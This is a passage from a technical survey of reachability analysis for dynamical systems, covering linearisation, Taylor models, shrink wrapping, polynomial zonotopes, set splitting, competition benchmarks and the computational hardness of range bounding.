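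The latest ARCH-COMP results for linear systems appeared in July 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes eight problems and two participating tools, CORA and JuliaReach, but does not rank the tools because the problems are so varied. In the full report, the heat problem now comes in sizes from 125 to one million variables. Like the billion-variable example, it gains variables by dividing the same block into smaller cells, so even its largest version has a very sparse matrix.

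## Taylor models and nonlinear systems

For linear systems, an analyst can track the starting states and the disturbances separately and add the results, which is why the running sum works. This separation fails for nonlinear systems because the effect of a disturbance depends on the state it acts on. Tools handle nonlinear systems in two main ways. Some replace the system at each step with a linear one and treat the approximation error as an extra disturbance. Others compute a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

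### Linearising at each step

Wetzlinger and colleagues set out the linearising method for continuous systems:

1. Pick a point near the middle of the current set and compute the matrix A of slopes there.
2. Compute the reachable set of the linear system that has this matrix.
3. Guess a set that contains the linearisation error. Compute the error that could arise if the guess were right, and enlarge the guess until it contains the computed error.
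4. Add the effect of this error set to the linear result, then reduce the number of generators.

The third step needs a guess because the error depends on the states' paths during the step, and those paths depend on the error. With a discrete rule, one evaluation over the current set is enough.

Linearisation error comes from curvature, so it grows with the square of the set's size. Take one variable, a set of radius r, a slope of size a at its centre, and a second derivative no larger than 2c. The error is then at most c·r², and the computed radius obeys

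r(k+1) = a·r(k) + c·r(k)²

With a = 0.9 and c = 1, the linear part shrinks the set by 10 percent per step. This shrinkage balances the nonlinear growth at r = (1 − a)/c = 0.1. Smaller sets shrink towards zero, and larger ones grow without limit.

| Step | Radius, starting at 0.09 | Radius, starting at 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.130 |
| 20 | 0.056 | 0.234 |
| 25 | 0.044 | 0.653 |
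| 30 | 0.032 | 1,281 |

The second set looks manageable for 20 steps. Once the squared term dominates, each step roughly squares the radius, so it grows much faster than exponentially. The radius is 1.6 million at step 31 and 2.7 trillion at step 32.

Whether this growth is true or artificial depends on the system. Under the rule x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + x(k)², a state that starts at 0.11 follows the last column. Under x(k+1) = 0.405·sin(20x(k)/9), the slope at zero is again 0.9 and the second derivative again stays between −2 and 2, but every state moves at least 10 percent closer to zero at each step. The true radius after 30 steps is below 0.005, so the growth computed with that fixed bound on the second derivative is entirely artificial. Recomputing the bound over the current set at each step would prevent it in this example, because the second derivative is small near zero.

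Any other error lowers the threshold. If order reduction or a disturbance adds 0.0016 to the radius at every step, sets that start with a radius below 0.08 settle at 0.02, and those that start above 0.08 grow without bound. If it adds more than 0.0025, every set grows without bound, however small it is at the start.

Wetzlinger and colleagues found that linearisation was good enough for a seven-variable model of enzyme activity when each starting value could vary by 0.01 or 0.05 in either direction, but they needed a polynomial method at 0.1.

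The enclosures also blew up in Lohner's two runs on Neumaier's unstable system. In the longer run, which started at a distance of 2⁻⁸ from the unstable equilibrium, AWA still had an error below 0.01 at time 318.3. By time 322.1, its range for one variable was about −6,640 to 6,639, although the true orbit is a closed loop. Near the equilibrium, true distances grow like e^(1.5t), or roughly 300-fold over that interval, but the computed range widened more than a million-fold. In both runs, the enclosure included the equilibrium before the breakdown, so it covered orbits that leave in opposite directions.

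### Polynomials with an error interval

A Taylor model is a polynomial p together with an interval I. It represents a function f on a box D centred at x₀ if

f(x) lies in p(x − x₀) + I for every x in D

In reachability analysis, x is usually the starting state, so the polynomial describes how the current state depends on it. With several variables, each has its own polynomial and interval, and the intervals together form a remainder box. According to Neumaier, Lanford invented such forms around 1980. Martin Berz, Kyoko Makino and their group popularized them from 1996 under the name Taylor models.

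Let B(p) be an interval that contains every value of p on D. For Taylor models of degree m, the rules for addition and multiplication are:

(p, I) + (q, J) = (p + q, I + J)

(p, I) · (q, J) = (terms of p·q up to degree m, B(terms above degree m) + B(p)·J + B(q)·I + I·J)

The rule x(k+1) = x(k)·(1 − x(k)) shows the benefit. For a start in [0.4, 0.6], write x = 0.5 + s with s in [−0.1, 0.1]. The first step gives

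(0.5 + s)(0.5 − s) = 0.25 − s²

and the second gives

(0.25 − s²)(0.75 + s²) = 0.1875 − 0.5s² − s⁴

At degree 2, the last term goes into the remainder as [−0.0001, 0]. The resulting range is [0.1824, 0.1875], which is exact. Plain interval evaluation gave a range 39 times as wide.

For a differential equation, a tool can compute a polynomial approximation first and prove its error bound afterwards. JuliaReach, for example, adds a guessed remainder to the polynomial and substitutes the sum into the integral form of the equation. If the resulting remainder lies inside the guess, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution lies within the guessed remainder of the polynomial. Otherwise, JuliaReach enlarges the guess or shortens the time step.

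### Cancelling before bounding

Neumaier's function 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²), which is zero everywhere, shows where Taylor models gain most. To degree 3, the three fractions are

- 1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − x³ + x⁴/(1 + x)
- 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴/(1 − x)
- 2/(1 − x²) = 2 + 2x² + 2x⁴/(1 − x²)

The polynomial parts have ordinary numbers as coefficients, so they cancel completely. Only the remainders need interval arithmetic, and each contains the factor x⁴, which is at most 0.0001 on [−0.1, 0.1].

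| Method | Enclosure on [−0.1, 0.1] |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−0.202, 0.222] |
| Centred form | [−0.040, 0.040] |
| Taylor form, degree 1 | [−0.020, 0.022] |
| Taylor form, degree 3 | [−0.00020, 0.00022] |
| Taylor form, degree 5 | [−0.0000020, 0.0000022] |

Without cancellation, a Taylor form often gains little. For 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x) on a narrow interval around zero, Neumaier finds that a Taylor form of any degree is only marginally tighter than a centred form. A Taylor form can even be worse than plain evaluation, because expanding a formula creates repeated variables. On [−0.1, 0.1], plain evaluation of (1 + x)⁴ is exact, but evaluating the expanded polynomial by nested multiplication gives a range 15 percent too wide. For 1/(1 + x + 100x²) on the same interval, raising the degree worsens the result because the Taylor series diverges at the endpoints.

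### The dispute over wrapping

Berz claimed that Taylor models bring a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect" for differential equations. Neumaier called the claim unfounded because it had no theory and very few examples to support it.

His objection is that the remainder is stored as an error box, so Neumaier's lower bound on error growth applies to it. The polynomial part does not wrap, because it follows each starting state through the whole calculation. Raising the polynomial's degree does not help. In a linear system with a linear starting set, every coefficient above degree 1 is zero, so a Taylor model of degree 20 has the same remainder problem as one of degree 1.

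Neumaier accepted that Taylor models can greatly reduce the part of the wrapping effect that comes from nonlinearity. A nonlinear map bends a box into a curved shape. A polynomial can follow that curve, whereas a slanted box that encloses the shape also includes points outside it.

Makino and Berz proposed shrink wrapping, which enlarges the polynomial part of a Taylor model until its range also covers the remainder, and then sets the remainder to zero. Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, uses a one-variable example to show how enlarging a set can tighten later results. The example starts with p(x) = x on [−1, 1] and remainder [−0.1, 0.1]. Multiplying this Taylor model by itself gives the range [−0.21, 1.21], because the remainder interval does not keep track of its dependence on x. Shrink wrapping replaces the model with 1.1x and no remainder. The new model has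 the same range, but its square is 1.21x², whose range is [0, 1.21].

In a linear system, shrink wrapping reduces to the parallelepiped method and has the same weakness: the edges of the parallelepiped can become nearly parallel. Neumaier therefore expected it to do badly on volume-preserving systems with local instabilities. He expected it to work well on volume-preserving systems that are locally stable everywhere, such as the asteroid problem, but stressed that he had no proof.

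Bünger later found that the published theorem behind shrink wrapping was false. Makino and Berz multiplied the polynomial's output by a factor q slightly above 1 and argued that its boundary must move outwards in every direction. This is true of a box around zero but not of every curved set. Bünger's first counterexample is the map

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₂ + 0.24x₁² − 0.99)

on the square from −1 to 1, with a remainder of radius 0.0052. The formula gives q = 2. The original set contains the point (1, 0.25), the image of the corner (1, 1). For the doubled set to contain this point, x₁ would have to be 0.5 and x₂ would have to be 1.055, which is outside the square. The supposedly larger set therefore misses part of the original. A second counterexample works with arbitrarily small nonlinear terms and remainders.

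Bünger's correction stretches the input box before applying the polynomial, using p(qx) instead of q·p(x). In its simplest form, the proof requires every slope of the nonlinear part to be below 1/n in dimension n, so it permits less nonlinearity as the dimension grows. A refined version bounds each variable separately and gives much better results. Bünger notes that no complete error analysis yet explains why shrink wrapping works so well; the evidence for it is numerical.

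Preconditioning, Makino and Berz's other remedy, represents the set as a Taylor model in new coordinates, followed by a map back to the original ones. The remainder box then lies along the new axes. Choosing these axes by QR factorisation limits wrapping of the remainder, as it does for the error box in Lohner's method.

### Orbits and predators

The best-known evidence for Taylor models comes from asteroid orbits. Makino tuned both Lohner's AWA and her own Taylor-model program, COSY-VI, for the problem. Neumaier reports that COSY-VI overestimated about 1,000 times less per revolution but took about 60 times as much computing time. AWA completed only about three revolutions, and by then the COSY-VI enclosures were still too thin to see on a graph.

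Bünger compared several programs on a six-variable model of the asteroid 1997 XF11 that includes only the sun's gravity. The starting ranges were 10⁻⁷ wide for position and 10⁻⁶ for velocity. A distance of 1 is roughly the distance from the Earth to the sun. The table gives the computed width of one position coordinate. Bünger ran his own program, verifyode, on a faster computer than the others, so the times are only roughly comparable.

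| Program | Protection against wrapping | Width, 2.75 years | Width, 5.5 years | Seconds, 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA | moving axes | 0.000046 | 0.00089 | 5 |
| COSY-VI | shrink wrapping | 0.00019 | failed | – |
| COSY-VI | QR preconditioning and blunting | 0.000049 | 0.00015 | 3,427 |
| RIOT | shrink wrapping | 0.000041 | 0.0086 | 111,640 |
| verifyode | corrected shrink wrapping | 0.000043 | 0.00012 | 7,467 |

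These widths include the growth of the true reachable set, so they are not directly comparable with Makino's factor of 1,000. RIOT and the unpreconditioned version of COSY-VI use the original shrink wrapping, so their enclosures may not be valid.

AWA broke down after 7.4 years and verifyode after about 7.6, although verifyode used polynomials of degree 10. COSY-VI with QR preconditioning reached 23 years without trouble, and Bünger credits preconditioning for the difference. Over horizons this long, and for a starting set this narrow, the choice of axes seems to matter more than the ability to represent curved sets.

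The polynomials matter more when the starting set is wider. Bünger also tested a two-variable predator-prey model with starting ranges 0.1 wide. AWA could not complete one cycle, but all three Taylor-model programs did, and with most settings their final width for the prey variable was between 0.42 and 0.47.

### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope combines curved sets with generators. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, write it as a sum of two kinds of term:

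- dependent generators, each multiplied by a product of powers of shared factors α₁, α₂, …
- independent generators, each multiplied by its own factor β

All the factors lie in [−1, 1]. An ordinary zonotope is the special case in which each α appears once, to the first power.

Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and a system computes y = x². The possible pairs (x, y) form a curve, (α, α²) with α in [−1, 1], which a polynomial zonotope stores exactly. Affine arithmetic replaces α² with 0.5 + 0.5β, where β is a new independent variable in [−1, 1], and this turns the curve into a box of area 2. If the next step computes x² − y, the polynomial zonotope gives zero, which is correct. The ordinary zonotope produced by affine arithmetic gives [−1, 1], because the link between y and x is lost.

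The set described by any Taylor model can be written exactly as a polynomial zonotope, with the remainder box becoming n independent axis-parallel generators. A linear map then transforms these generators without enclosing them in a new box, so the remainder avoids the growth that Neumaier described as long as the tool does not have to reduce the number of generators. Neumaier had already judged Kühn's zonotope techniques the most promising to combine with Taylor models.

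An earlier version of polynomial zonotopes stored a generator for every combination of factors up to a chosen degree, or about 30 million generators for 20 factors and degree 10. The sparse version stores only the combinations that occur. If the order stays fixed, every operation takes time polynomial in the dimension n. Kochdumper and Althoff give a running time for quadratic maps that grows roughly as n³ for each output variable.

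### Tuning the trade-off automatically

In nonlinear tools, longer time steps increase the linearisation error, while shorter ones require more order reductions, which also add error. Wetzlinger and colleagues wrote that users must balance these two sources of error by tuning because "there exists no wrapping-free algorithm to date" for nonlinear systems.

The tuning algorithm estimates at each step how large the set would be after a short period for various step sizes, and chooses the step size with the smallest estimate. It assumes that every reduction multiplies the radius by 1 + 2ζ, where ζ is the permitted relative error. With ζ set to 0.0005 for linearisation, 1,000 reductions would multiply the radius by 2.7.

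The algorithm also adjusts the number of generators and, when linearising, the degree of the expansion used to bound the error. In a model of an algal bloom, it cut the time step to 0.012 and kept up to 20 generators per variable during a sharp turn in the dynamics, and later raised the time step to 0.4.

Wetzlinger and colleagues also proved that the accumulated abstraction error, which comes from replacing the true dynamics with simpler ones, is at most a constant times a power of the step size. The constant depends on the horizon. The proof does not account for order reduction, so it does not show that shorter steps always help in practice.

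To measure tightness, they divided the width covered by 1,000 simulations by the computed width, taking the worst variable. A ratio of 1 would mean no excess. Simulations rarely reach the extremes, so the true tightness is at least as good as these figures:

| System | Variables | Ratio, linearised | Seconds | Ratio, polynomial | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.20 | 5.5 | 0.66 | 26 |
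| Rössler system | 3 | 0.17 | 2.7 | 0.66 | 13.7 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 0.83 | 4.1 | 0.96 | 10.8 |
| Lotka–Volterra | 5 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 4.1 |
| Biological model | 7 | 0.71 | 1.8 | 0.92 | 10.7 |
| Genetic model | 9 | 0.79 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 2.7 |

Polynomial zonotopes were tighter on every system here but took about three to six times as long. Order reduction added so much error that the algorithm could rarely simplify the sets by much. In one two-variable system, it kept more than 400 generators.

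There still appears to be no wrapping-free algorithm for nonlinear systems. *TERA* (2026), which presents a new Taylor-model framework for continuous, hybrid and stochastic systems, describes Taylor models as mitigating wrapping, not removing it. *RAZeR* (November 2026) still aims to limit the error that order reduction adds at each step of a nonlinear analysis.

### The ARCH-COMP results

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for nonlinear systems. For the July 2026 edition, Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in the nonlinear *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, list six tools and seven problems. The 2025 edition had five tools, and Geretti and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, give detailed results. This table shows computing times in seconds for four tools that propagate sets, using the hardest version of each problem:

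| Problem | Variables | Horizon | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey, with a circular boundary | 2 | 3.64 | 96 | 8.8 | 23 | 1.2 |
| Chemical reaction | 3 | 40 | 612 | 321 | 6,287 | 3,810 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 200 minutes | failed | 35 | 147 | 110 |
| Coupled oscillators | 5 | 7 | failed | 526 | 990 | 1.5 |
| Enzyme activity | 7 | 20 | 305 | 242 | 1,942 | 5.1 |
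| Car following a planned path | 10 | one traffic scenario | not supported | 150 | 357 | 168 |

The remaining problem, a power grid, has 15 differential equations plus algebraic constraints. In the linear category, by contrast, Althoff et al. include a beam model with 200 to 2,000 variables.

The coupled oscillators caused the most trouble, although they have only five variables, one of which is an unknown constant. CORA split the starting set into 13 pieces and added two artificial boundaries at which it could shrink the computed set. Geretti and colleagues (2025) write that without these measures the set "would explode in size". Ariadne would have needed too many pieces to finish in a reasonable time. DynIbex needed 363 separate runs and checked only part of the worst case.

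JuliaReach took 1.5 seconds on the same problem. It used Taylor models that were linear in the starting state, as on all six problems in the table, so its speed did not come from using curved sets. On the car problem, it treated the disturbances as unknown constants because it does not support disturbances that vary over time, so that result is weaker than the others.

Some tools can also produce much tighter bounds than others. For the enzyme model, the final width of the measured variable was 0.031 with JuliaReach, 0.060 with CORA, 0.21 with Ariadne and 2.07 with DynIbex, even though DynIbex split the starting set into 64 pieces.

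In the chemical reaction, the three concentrations always add to 1, so any width in their computed sum is over-approximation error. The competition required this width to be below 10⁻⁵ at time 40. All four tools met this requirement, but on the hardest version they needed about 26,000 to 147,000 steps.

The fifth tool, the theorem prover KeYmaera X, proved in half a second that the sum stays constant for every choice of reaction rates. It reasoned about the equations without computing a reachable set. It was much less efficient at checking a Taylor model, taking 54 million proof steps to certify the first 0.1 time units of a simplified version of the coupled oscillators.

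## Splitting and the number of dimensions

Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes reduce nonlinear error by following the shape of the reachable set more closely. Splitting reduces it by keeping the shapes simple and making them smaller. The analyst cuts a set into pieces, encloses the states reachable from each piece, and takes the union of the enclosures. Every starting state lies in at least one piece, so the union contains the whole reachable set.

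For x(1 − x) on [0.4, 0.6], cutting the input into equal pieces reduces the excess width as follows:

| Pieces | Excess, plain evaluation | Excess, centred form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.0025 |
| 8 | 0.0225 | 0.000625 |

As their approximation orders of 1 and 2 predict, each halving roughly halves the plain excess and soon cuts the centred excess fourfold.

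Over many steps, a single cut can matter far more. In the sine example from the previous section, a starting set of radius 0.11, just above the threshold of 0.1, grew to a computed radius of 1,281 by step 30. Cutting it in half gives two sets of radius 0.055, both below the threshold, and the same calculation gives each a radius of about 0.005 at step 30.

### Counting the pieces

Halving every side of an n-dimensional box k times makes 2^(kn) pieces. Halving each side three times makes 262,144 pieces in six dimensions, and halving each side once makes about 10³⁰ pieces in 100 dimensions.

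A higher-order method needs fewer pieces for the same accuracy. If the excess scales as εˢ, reducing it by a factor F takes about F^(n/s) pieces. In six dimensions, reducing the excess a hundredfold takes about 10¹² pieces with plain evaluation (s = 1) and about 10⁶ with the centred form (s = 2). Both counts still grow exponentially with n.

A longer horizon also requires more pieces. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) bounds the width of a computed box after time t by e^(ct) times its starting width, plus terms for the disturbance and for errors in bounding the controller. The constant c is the fastest rate at which boxes expand in the region they pass through. If c is 1 per second, halving every side keeps the first term within a given tolerance for only 0.69 seconds longer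 but requires 2ⁿ times as many pieces. Extending the horizon by t seconds this way multiplies the number of pieces by about e^(nct), so the exponent is proportional to the product of the dimension and the added time.

This estimate is pessimistic because smaller pieces may pass through regions with a lower c, and if the set stretches in only one direction, only that side needs more cuts. If c is negative, the effect of the starting width fades without any splitting. But splitting the starting set does not shrink the disturbance, which acts in full on every piece.

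Pieces don't depend on one another, so a computer can process them in parallel. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, timed this on a four-variable vehicle model. Going from one piece to 1,296 (six per variable) raised the time from 0.011 to 11.1 seconds on an ordinary processor, but only from 0.018 to 0.198 seconds on a graphics card. Halving each of those pieces along every variable would make 20,736. With 20 variables, halving each variable's range just once makes about a million pieces, so even a million processors working perfectly in parallel would only offset that one round of splitting.

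### Choosing where to cut

Often only a few variables cause the nonlinear error. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) ran the set-based tool NNV on a rover with two position variables and a heading. They cut the set into 100 slices along the heading only, because the equations of motion contain its sine and cosine. Cutting all three variables as finely would have made a million pieces. If m of the n variables need k halvings each, the count is 2^(km), so a system with 100 variables, three of which need three halvings each, takes 512 pieces.

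A common rule is to split the variable with the widest range. *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) uses this rule and reports that splitting too often can slow the proof down, because each split creates more cases to check. The widest variable is also not always the best one to split, because a variable that enters the equations linearly adds no linearisation error, however wide its range.

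*Divide and Discard* (Holzinger and Althoff, 2026) avoids exponential growth in computation by capping the number of pieces. Its algorithm repeatedly halves boxes along their widest side, after scaling the variables so that the choice of units doesn't matter. With a fixed cap and a fixed number of measured quantities, the work per step grows only with n². But a cap of 1,000 pieces allows only about ten successive halvings of any one box, so with 100 variables about 90 sides are never halved. This is acceptable when estimating the state of a running system, as the algorithm does, because each new measurement shrinks the boxes and eliminates many of them, but a proof about future behavior has no measurements to use.

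Zonotopes are harder than boxes to split without overlap. The usual method halves one generator g and shifts the centre by g/2 in each direction, but the two pieces can overlap. Splitting the earlier hexagon of area 8 along its generator (0.5, 0.5) gives two pieces of area 6, each three-quarters of the original instead of half. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that divides a zonotope into smaller ones that don't overlap.

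They also split only the boundary of the starting set. In a system without disturbances, different solutions of a differential equation cannot meet, so the boundary of the starting set moves to the boundary of the reachable set. Ren and colleagues use this property to compute inner approximations, which contain only reachable states. The reduction in pieces is limited because an n-dimensional box has 2n faces to split. With three variables and each side halved five times, splitting the boundary gives 6,144 pieces, compared with 32,768 for the whole box. With six variables and each side halved three times, the boundary gives more pieces than the whole box, 393,216 against 262,144.

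### Measured gains and costs

Harapanahalli and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of splitting on a system with two state variables, position and velocity, controlled by a small neural network. The horizon is five steps. Their adaptive algorithm, ReachMM-CG, follows each box for a fraction of a step and estimates how wide it will become. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the algorithm goes back and splits the box by halving every side. ReachLP and ReachMM make all their splits at the start.

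| Method | Splitting | Final area | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachLP | 4 pieces | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| ReachLP | 16 pieces | 0.010 | 3.15 |
| ReachMM | two rounds at the start | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| ReachMM | six rounds at the start | 0.0090 | 1.47 |
| ReachMM-CG | up to six rounds, when needed | 0.0075 | 0.83 |

Going from 4 to 16 pieces made ReachLP's final area 15 times smaller and its running time 15 times longer. The last two rows are the fairest test of adaptive splitting because both methods compute their bounds in the same way. Adaptive splitting cut the area by a sixth and the time by more than 40 percent.

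The gain was smaller on a vehicle model with four variables. The width limits applied only to the two position variables, but every cut still halved all four sides and made 16 pieces. With up to two rounds of cuts, adaptive splitting took 22 percent less time and reduced the final volume by 2 percent.

Using a better set shape can reduce over-approximation more than splitting the set. Wan and Jaulin (2024), in *Reducing the wrapping effect of set computation via Delaunay triangulation*, followed a two-variable nonlinear system for two steps. A single box ended with an area of 0.0127, and splitting the starting box in two reduced this to 0.0119. A zonotope ended with an area of 0.0058 without splitting, and splitting it reduced this only to 0.0057.

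Extra splits can also bring little or no improvement. In one test in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024), going from 10 to 30 splits lowered the relative error from 0.41 to 0.34 percent but raised the computation time from under a second to 227 seconds. In another, 30 splits took 51 minutes and left the error at 0.49 percent, the same as with 10. The paper's method, which doesn't split, had no error in either test and took about 16 seconds.

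### The cluster effect

Analysts often combine splitting with a search called branch and bound. To prove that a function stays above a limit, the search discards every piece whose computed lower bound is above the limit and splits the others again. To find a minimum, it uses the lowest value found so far as the limit. *Certified Global Minima for a Benchmark of Difficult Optimization Problems* (2020) gives the example of x⁴ − 4x² on [−1, 4]. The function equals −3 at x = 1, so its minimum is at most −3. Plain evaluation on [3, 4] gives [17, 220], so the search can discard that piece without splitting it further.

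Pieces close to a minimum are much harder to discard, because the function there is barely above its lowest value. Many small boxes can survive around the minimum and account for most of the computation. Du and Kearfott first studied this cluster effect. A rough calculation shows how it depends on approximation order.

At a distance r from a minimum, a smooth function is usually about a·r² above its lowest value, for some constant a. On a box of width ε, a method of order s may put the lower bound too low by C·εˢ. The search cannot discard the box if a·r² is smaller than C·εˢ, so boxes survive out to a distance of about √(C/a)·ε^(s/2). Their number is then roughly proportional to

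(r/ε)ⁿ = (C/a)^(n/2) · ε^(n(s−2)/2)

| Order | Effect of making the boxes ten times narrower |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^(n/2) times as many survive: 10 times for n = 2, 1,000 times for n = 6 |
| 2 | about the same number survive, but that number can be exponential in n |
| 3 | the number falls by a factor of 10^(n/2), until only a few are left |

At order 2, if C/a is 4, the factor (C/a)^(n/2) is 2ⁿ.

Authors disagree about which order is enough to avoid the cluster effect. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) says that overcoming it takes at least order 2, and *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020) says that order 2 generally avoids it. Neumaier writes that the effect is unavoidable below order 3. They differ mostly in what they count as avoiding it. Order 2 stops the cluster from growing as the boxes shrink, but in high dimensions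 the remaining cluster may still be too large to process.

Order 3 is hard to achieve with many variables because it requires very accurate bounds on polynomials. It also doesn't prevent clusters when the minimum lies in a nearly flat valley, where a is tiny in some directions and the boxes must become very narrow before the higher order helps. Some programs instead prove that a region around a known minimum contains no other solution, then remove it. Order 2 is enough for finding the zeros of a system of equations, so centred forms prevent clusters near well-behaved zeros.

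A safety proof with some margin can avoid the worst clustering. If the function always stays at least d away from the limit, the search can discard every box narrower than about (d/C)^(1/s). With d = 0.01 and C = 1, that width is 0.01 at order 1 and 0.1 at order 2. Clusters therefore slow the search most when the system passes very close to its safety limit.

### Polynomials and grids

Other methods pay for dimension in different ways. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to

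(n + d)! / (n!·d!)

coefficients. For degree 5, this is 462 with six variables and about 96.6 million with 100. A Taylor model needs one such polynomial for each variable, so with 100 variables the coefficients alone could take up about 77 gigabytes. This growth is not exponential if the degree stays fixed. Doubling the number of variables from 100 to 200 multiplies the number of coefficients by about 30. Many coefficients may also be zero, and sparse polynomial zonotopes take advantage of this.

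The polynomial still has to be bounded over a box, which can make splitting necessary again. Neumaier discusses a claim that Taylor models "offer a cure for the dimensionality curse", the exponential growth of work with dimension. He found that in early optimisation tests they seemed to delay this growth "very little".

Hamilton–Jacobi methods lay a grid over the state space instead of following a set. They start with a function that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones. They then solve a partial differential equation backwards from the end of the horizon. The solution gives the lowest value the function can take during any run from each grid point. If that value is positive, no disturbance can drive the system from that point into the unsafe set within the horizon.

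This avoids wrapping because the method never encloses a set in a simpler shape. A longer horizon mainly adds time steps, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with dimension. A grid with 100 points per variable has 100ⁿ points in n dimensions.

| Variables | Pieces, each side halved once | Coefficients, degree 5 | Grid points, 100 per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 56 | 10⁶ |
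| 6 | 64 | 462 | 10¹² |
| 20 | about 10⁶ | 53,130 | 10⁴⁰ |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 96.6 million | 10²⁰⁰ |

Lin and colleagues used a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points to analyse a taxiing aircraft over 20 seconds, and each calculation took at most 2 seconds on a graphics card. With six variables and 101 points for each, a calculation would take about 24 days at the same speed per point, and storing one number per point would take at least 4 terabytes.

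They also compared their grid method with NNV on the rover, using each to compute the states from which the rover might hit an obstacle. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the grid method took about 27 seconds on a graphics card.

NNV enclosed the set in a box at every step, so this test doesn't show that set-based methods in general are so loose. The grid result approximates the solution between grid points, so it is not an exact reference, and it is a strict guarantee only if the analyst bounds that approximation error.

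### Sampling and learned models

Random sampling can avoid exponential growth with dimension if the analyst estimates a probability instead of computing a set that covers every case. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 38,000 independent runs are enough to estimate the probability of a given event to within 0.01 with 99.9 percent confidence, whatever the number of variables.

*Voronoi Partition-based Scenario Reduction for Fast Sampling-based Stochastic Reachability Computation* (2018) uses this inequality for linear systems with random disturbances. It estimates the probability that a system reaches its target while avoiding danger. With 2,000 samples grouped into 100 clusters, the estimate was 0.860 and took 2.7 seconds. An established method gave 0.862 in 66 seconds.

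Such results depend on the assumed distribution of disturbances, so they do not apply if an adversary chooses the disturbances. They also leave some chance of failure. If N random runs are all safe, the analyst can say with 99.9 percent confidence that the probability of failure is below about 6.9/N. Showing that it is below one in a million at that confidence takes about 6.9 million safe runs.

Using samples to find the worst case is less reliable. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of the rover from each grid point, with random errors in its state estimate. The results had settled after 1,000 runs but still missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation found, so stable results did not mean the worst cases had been found.

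A neural network can also replace the Hamilton–Jacobi grid by learning to satisfy the same equation approximately at sampled states, which avoids computing a value at every grid point. Lin and colleagues suggest learning-based tools for larger problems. But a low average training error does not limit the error at every state, so the network may label some unsafe states as safe unless a separate check rules this out.

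Koopman methods fit a linear model, usually with extra variables, to data from a nonlinear system. The analyst can then use the efficient methods for linear systems. The resulting proof covers the fitted model, but it extends to the real system only if the analyst can bound the difference between the two.

### How hard range bounding is

Finding the exact range of a polynomial over a box is NP-hard, even for polynomials of degree 2. The proof uses the maximum cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Give each point i a variable xᵢ between 0 and 1, and add up

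xᵢ + xⱼ − 2·xᵢ·xⱼ

over all the links. When every variable is 0 or 1, this sum counts the links between the two groups. It is linear in each variable separately, so moving the variables one at a time to 0 or 1 never needs to lower it. Its maximum over the box is therefore the size of the largest cut. Deciding whether a cut of a given size exists is NP-complete, so computing the maximum is NP-hard. Approximating it to within less than 1/2 is just as hard, because the answer is a whole number.

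So no algorithm can bound every such polynomial that accurately in polynomial time unless P = NP. Whether P = NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. NP-hardness does not prove that the problem takes exponential time, and it describes only the worst case, so particular systems may be much easier.

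Researchers often based the stronger claim on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for n variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

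2^(O(n·log log n / √log n))

Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With base-2 logarithms, the factor log log n / √log n is still about 0.97 for a million variables, ignoring the constant hidden in the big-O notation.

Lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis have lost that support but are not necessarily false. The new algorithm doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he also predicts that no version of it will ever beat the search method that practical SAT solvers already use.

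The number of pieces that splitting produces does not depend on either hypothesis, since halving every side of a 100-dimensional box makes 2¹⁰⁰ pieces whether or not P = NP. These counts apply only to splitting, and a different method may avoid them, as the running sum does for linear systems with many variables.

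## Systems controlled by neural networks

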